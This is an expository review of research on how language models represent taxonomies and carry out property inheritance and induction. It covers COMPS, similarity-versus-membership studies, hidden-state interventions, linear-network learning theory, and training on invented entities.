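Property inheritance is the inference from a category to its members, so if birds have a property, robins have it too. Property induction is less certain and can also go from one member of a category to another. If robins have sesamoid bones, sparrows probably do, but whales may not. Psychologists choose properties that people know nothing about, so that people have to answer from how the animals are related. The same choice matters for language models, because a model may have learned from its training text that robins fly and could then answer correctly without using a taxonomy.

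Models with similar taxonomic knowledge can differ in how well they apply it. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, compared text-only models with versions that had also trained on images. The image-trained versions often did better on written questions that required a taxonomy. The two groups did not differ significantly in their taxonomic knowledge, but they did differ in how they represented the questions.

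### COMPS and its distractors

Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, tested inheritance with an invented animal, the wug. The phrase "can fly" should be more probable after "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug" than after the same text with "penguin". In a harder version, the text introduces two invented animals: "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin." The model then has to give flight to the wug and not to the dax. These are the average accuracies of 22 models on animal concepts, where guessing gives 50%:

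| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| real animals only | 67.1% |
| one invented animal | 68.9% |
| two invented animals, the wrong one first | 59.2% |
| two invented animals, the wrong one last | 47.2% |

The second row does not by itself show inheritance, because the models were also right about the wug in 41% of the cases where they were wrong about the real animals, and so had no correct fact to inherit. When the text mentioned the wrong animal last, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) fell 26 points below chance, because it tended to assign the property to the most recently mentioned animal.

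Part of the failure came from the prompt. In *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024) gave 12 models up to six solved examples, and many then did about as well on the invented animals as on real ones. But when the question was which of the two animals had a flat tail, several models chose the animal in the same position as the right answer in the examples. Four models further trained to follow instructions stayed above chance on average, though one of them tended to choose the first animal even when the right answer in the examples came second.

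These models are small and old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. COMPS is also a limited test of a model's stored taxonomy. The prompt states that a wug is a robin, so a model could pass without having stored the fact that robins are birds.

### Category membership or similarity

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, left the is-a link out of prompts such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?", where *daxable* is an invented word. A dispute in psychology motivated the study. In 1998 Steven Sloman found that people extend a property from birds to robins more readily than from birds to penguins, although they agree that robins and penguins are both birds. He concluded that people may be judging similarity instead of consulting a taxonomy.

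To separate category membership from similarity, Rodriguez and colleagues paired 2,016 true members with their categories and added an equal number of non-members, half of them similar to the category. A headlight, for example, is similar to *vehicle* but isn't one. They measured similarity in two ways, from a language model's vectors for word senses and from people's choices of the odd one out among three objects.

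All four models answered mostly in line with category membership, with accuracies from 79% to 90%. They were also more likely to answer "Yes" when the two concepts were similar. When similarity was measured from human choices, its rank correlation with the probability of "Yes" was 0.59 to 0.68. These correlations overstate the role of similarity because Rodriguez and colleagues computed each category's vector as the average of its members' vectors, which makes members similar to their category.

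Comparing members only with other members avoids this problem. On average, the models gave "Yes" a higher probability for similar members than for dissimilar ones, but the probability was mostly above 0.5 for both. For similar non-members, it was usually below 0.5, except with Llama 3 8B on one measure. So membership seems to determine most answers, while similarity shifts the model's confidence and changes the answer in some close cases.

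### Locating the judgement inside the model

Rodriguez and colleagues then intervened on the hidden states. Suppose one prompt asks about birds and orchids and another about birds and robins. If some part of the hidden state represents whether the second concept is a kind of the first, copying that part from the robin prompt into the orchid prompt should change the answer from "No" to "Yes". Their method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation of the hidden state and then replaces some of the rotated coordinates.

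Copying worked well at the last token of the second noun, around layer 10 in Mistral 7B and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B. It had little effect at the first noun, as expected, because a left-to-right model hasn't yet reached *robins* when it processes *birds*. As a control, the researchers trained the same search to produce two irrelevant words instead of "Yes" and "No". The scores were always lower, so the search was not simply forcing arbitrary outputs.

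In the table, a copy succeeds if the model then gives the answer that the taxonomy requires. The hard pairs are dissimilar members and similar non-members, and the similarity measure is the one based on human choices:

| Model | Accuracy without copying | Copying, ordinary pairs | Copying, hard pairs | "Yes" becomes "No" when nouns swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
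| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

Rodriguez and colleagues infer from the drop on hard pairs that taxonomy and similarity are entangled in the models' representations. The size of the drop depends heavily on the choice of measure, and with the word-sense measure it was only 0.03 to 0.05. The models' own mistakes could also cause a drop. The score counts agreement with the true taxonomy, so if a model already misjudges a hard pair, copying its judgement perfectly still counts as a failure. The close match between the first two columns suggests that these mistakes limit the score. The experiment shows that similarity affects the judgement these models use, but a representation of membership that is less affected by similarity could exist elsewhere in the network.

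The last column concerns the direction of inference. If robins are daxable, it doesn't follow that birds are, although people often find such a generalisation plausible. Models that answered "Yes" to the original question often did the same for the reversed one. These results depend heavily on wording. A different prompt raised Gemma 2 2B's figure from 0.24 to 0.55.

The effect of the copied coordinates also depends more on the order of the nouns in Gemma 2 9B than in Gemma 2 2B. Rodriguez and colleagues took cases where copying at the second noun had turned a "No" into a "Yes" and swapped the nouns. Copying then produced a "Yes" in only 7% or 8% of cases in the 9B model, compared with 71% to 77% in the 2B model. A symmetric distance between *bird* and *robin* could explain most of the 2B model's behaviour, but not the 9B model's.

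### Why broad distinctions come first

A network can generalise along a taxonomy without storing any is-a links, as Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, demonstrated. They studied a network that takes an item as input and outputs its properties, with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps. Their example has four items. The version below adds *grows* and *has roots* to the five properties they list, so that the calculation comes out evenly:

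| Property | canary | salmon | oak | rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition breaks this table into patterns, each of which links a group of items to a group of properties. Each pattern's singular value measures its strength and can be calculated from the number of properties that items share. An item shares 3 properties with itself, canary and salmon share 2, and canary and oak share 1. The squared singular value is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 for the contrast between animals and plants, and 3 − 2 = 1 for the contrast between canary and salmon.

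| Singular value | canary | salmon | oak | rose | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √7 ≈ 2.65 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| √3 ≈ 1.73 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 4.6 |

Saxe and colleagues proved that a pattern with singular value s takes a time of about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

to learn, where τ sets the unit of time and ε is the pattern's small initial strength. The last column uses ε = 0.01. The network therefore learns what all four items have in common, then separates animals from plants, and only later separates canary from salmon. Without the hidden layer, all the patterns would take about the same time.

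This order produces temporary errors. When the network has learned the first two patterns but not the third, it can't distinguish canary from salmon, so its output for "salmon can fly" is 0.5. The output returns to 0 once the network learns the third pattern. Saxe and colleagues compare this to false beliefs that children hold even though no one could have taught them, such as that worms have bones.

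The same network also does property induction. Suppose it learns that canaries have a new property, and only the weights from the hidden layer to that property change. If h_i and h_j are the hidden vectors of canary and another item, the output for the other item is

(h_i · h_j) / ‖h_i‖².

Each coordinate of an item's hidden vector is the item's entry in one pattern multiplied by the square root of that pattern's learned strength. By the end of training, the learned strength reaches the pattern's singular value. The fully trained network therefore extends the property to salmon with strength 0.37 and to oak with strength 0.14. If the network had learned only the first two patterns, these values would be 1 and 0.21. Generalisation narrows as the network learns, as it does in children.

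This makes Sloman's choice between similarity and taxonomy less sharp. The network generalises purely by similarity, but concepts that are closer in the taxonomy are also more similar in the network because they share more properties.

### Eight invented entities

Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, tested whether real language models learn in this way from ordinary next-token prediction. They invented eight entities, such as *bisder* and *ruper*, and placed them at the bottom of a binary tree of depth 3. Each of the seven branching points, including the root, has two properties of its own, such as "gruffles deakly", which all the entities below it share. The text only states which entity has which property, in sentences built from 30 templates, and never names the categories.

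Sobotka and colleagues added these sentences to the training data of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, and continued training them. In their main runs, they resumed Pythia 160M about a third of the way through its original training and OLMo 2 1B a little under halfway. They trained for 10,000 steps. In the first 5,000, each batch contained 28 sequences of the original training text and 4 of invented facts, which made up 2% to 4% of the tokens.

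One entity, say bisder, also has a probe property P that the text never attributes to its sibling, ruper. Each of the six entities outside this pair has a control property of its own. If the model generalises along the tree, it should give ruper a higher probability of P than of the control properties. The induction advantage measures the difference:

(1/|F|) Σ [ log p(P | f(E)) − (1/6) Σ log p(Cᵢ | f(E)) ].

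E is the target entity, ruper. The outer sum runs over the set F of test templates, and f(E) is a template with the entity's name filled in. The inner sum runs over the six control properties Cᵢ. If P has probability 0.02 and every control has probability 0.005, the advantage is log 4 ≈ 1.39. To make the comparison fair, P and the controls share a verb and differ only in their adverbs, which all have the same number of tokens. Ten of the 12 test templates did not appear in training.

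Both Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B assigned the highest probability to facts they had seen, a lower probability to P transferred to its sibling, and the lowest to the controls. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the training text, the gap between P and the controls disappeared. Because they changed the training data directly, this is good causal evidence that the shared properties produce the transfer. The same order held for Pythia 160M at its original batch size, where the invented facts made up about 0.1% of the tokens, although the gap took longer to appear.

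### Recovering the tree

The hidden states changed as Saxe and colleagues' theory predicts. In the middle layers, two entities had higher cosine similarity the more specific the category they shared. Sobotka and colleagues also clustered the entities by their hidden states at layer 8 (the section on distances covers this kind of test). The clustering recovered the whole tree for OLMo 2 1B and nearly all of it for Pythia 160M. It did not recover the tree for either model before the training on invented facts.

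The clustering method pairs off all the groups in every round, so it can only produce balanced binary trees. There are 315 ways to arrange eight names in such a tree, so a perfect match by luck is unlikely, but more likely than it would be with an unrestricted method.

The induction advantage is a weaker test than the clustering, because it averages over all six controls. A model that had learned only the four sibling pairs, and nothing about the levels above, would also have a positive advantage. Saxe and colleagues' formula gives a more detailed prediction. Using only the shared properties, and assuming that each fact occurs equally often, it predicts how strongly a new property should transfer to ruper:

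| Source of the property | Number of entities | Properties shared with ruper | Predicted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| sibling | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| other pair in the same half | 2 | 4 | 0.37 |
| other half of the tree | 4 | 2 | 0.14 |

A direct test of the upper level would compare the two controls in the second row with the four in the third. If both groups transfer equally well, the model's behaviour reflects less of the tree than its hidden states do.

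### Larger models generalise less

Models that had trained longer on ordinary text before seeing the invented facts generally had a larger induction advantage. With the same invented data, the advantage was smaller in larger models, falling from Pythia 70M to Pythia 2.8B and from OLMo 2 1B to OLMo 2 7B. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise individual facts quickly, which leaves less pressure to represent entities through their shared categories. Larger Pythia models did memorise faster.

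Other explanations are possible. Each model kept the learning rate from its original training, so the models may differ in more than size. The data also give a reason not to generalise, because every shared property belongs to at least two entities, while P and the controls each belong to exactly one. A model that learned this pattern would predict that only bisder has P, and larger models may be better at learning it. One could test this by adding several properties that siblings share but that the text states for only one member of some pairs. If larger models still generalised less, the memorisation account would be more convincing.

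The size result also holds only for a fixed amount of data. Developers usually increase data along with model size, and Sobotka and colleagues note that larger models may need more exposure before they generalise.

### Forgetting and context

Memorisation and transfer both faded within a few hundred steps after training on the invented facts stopped at step 5,000. Learning a second taxonomy that regrouped the same entities also erased the first, and these models learned the second taxonomy less well than models that had never seen the first.

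Sobotka and colleagues trained Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B only on the shared properties and introduced P and the controls in the prompt. After a few repetitions, the models extended P to the sibling more than they extended the controls, so categories learned in training can guide inferences about properties that appear only in the prompt. When the prompt grouped the entities differently, the models increasingly followed the new grouping without further training, and transfer to the new sibling overtook transfer to the old one.

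Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, also found that prompts allow more flexible inferences. They replaced the words in a real hierarchy of 110 categories with invented ones and gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Unlike Sobotka and colleagues, they named the categories. If gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, the model should conclude that gruds are rony. It was better at drawing such conclusions when the facts were in the prompt than after fine-tuning.

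The hardest test was also the closest to pure inheritance. For some categories, the model received only the name of the parent and had to infer everything else from it. Putting the facts in the prompt hardly helped. In Sobotka and colleagues' data, by contrast, ruper has all six of its shared properties in common with bisder. Transfer may be much easier when two concepts overlap in many properties than when a single is-a statement connects them.

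### Whether the geometry causes the transfer

Because the names are invented, earlier word associations can't explain why P transfers to ruper, whereas they could in any test with real animals. But the shared properties are themselves a co-occurrence signal. Each pair of entities shares 6, 4 or 2 properties, and these counts are enough to reconstruct the tree without any model. The results therefore fit Nava and Wyart's view that hierarchical geometry can come from co-occurrence, and they also show that models can generalise along a hierarchy learned this way. They do not test the is-a relation itself, because the categories have no names and there is no parent from which an entity could inherit.

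They also do not show that the geometry produces the transfer. Tree-like hidden states and taxonomic generalisation appeared after the same training, and either could be a by-product of whatever the model learned. In Saxe and colleagues' linear network, changing the hidden vectors necessarily changes the transfer because the formula for transfer contains them, but no such result exists for a transformer.

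An intervention could settle the question for Sobotka and colleagues' models. A researcher could move ruper's hidden state towards a pair in the other half of the tree and check whether P becomes less probable and that pair's control properties more probable. A shift of the same size in a random direction would be the control. Rodriguez and colleagues' copying experiments show that such edits can change inferences about properties. However, the part they copied represents a judgement about two nouns, and they did not test whether it contains tree distances.
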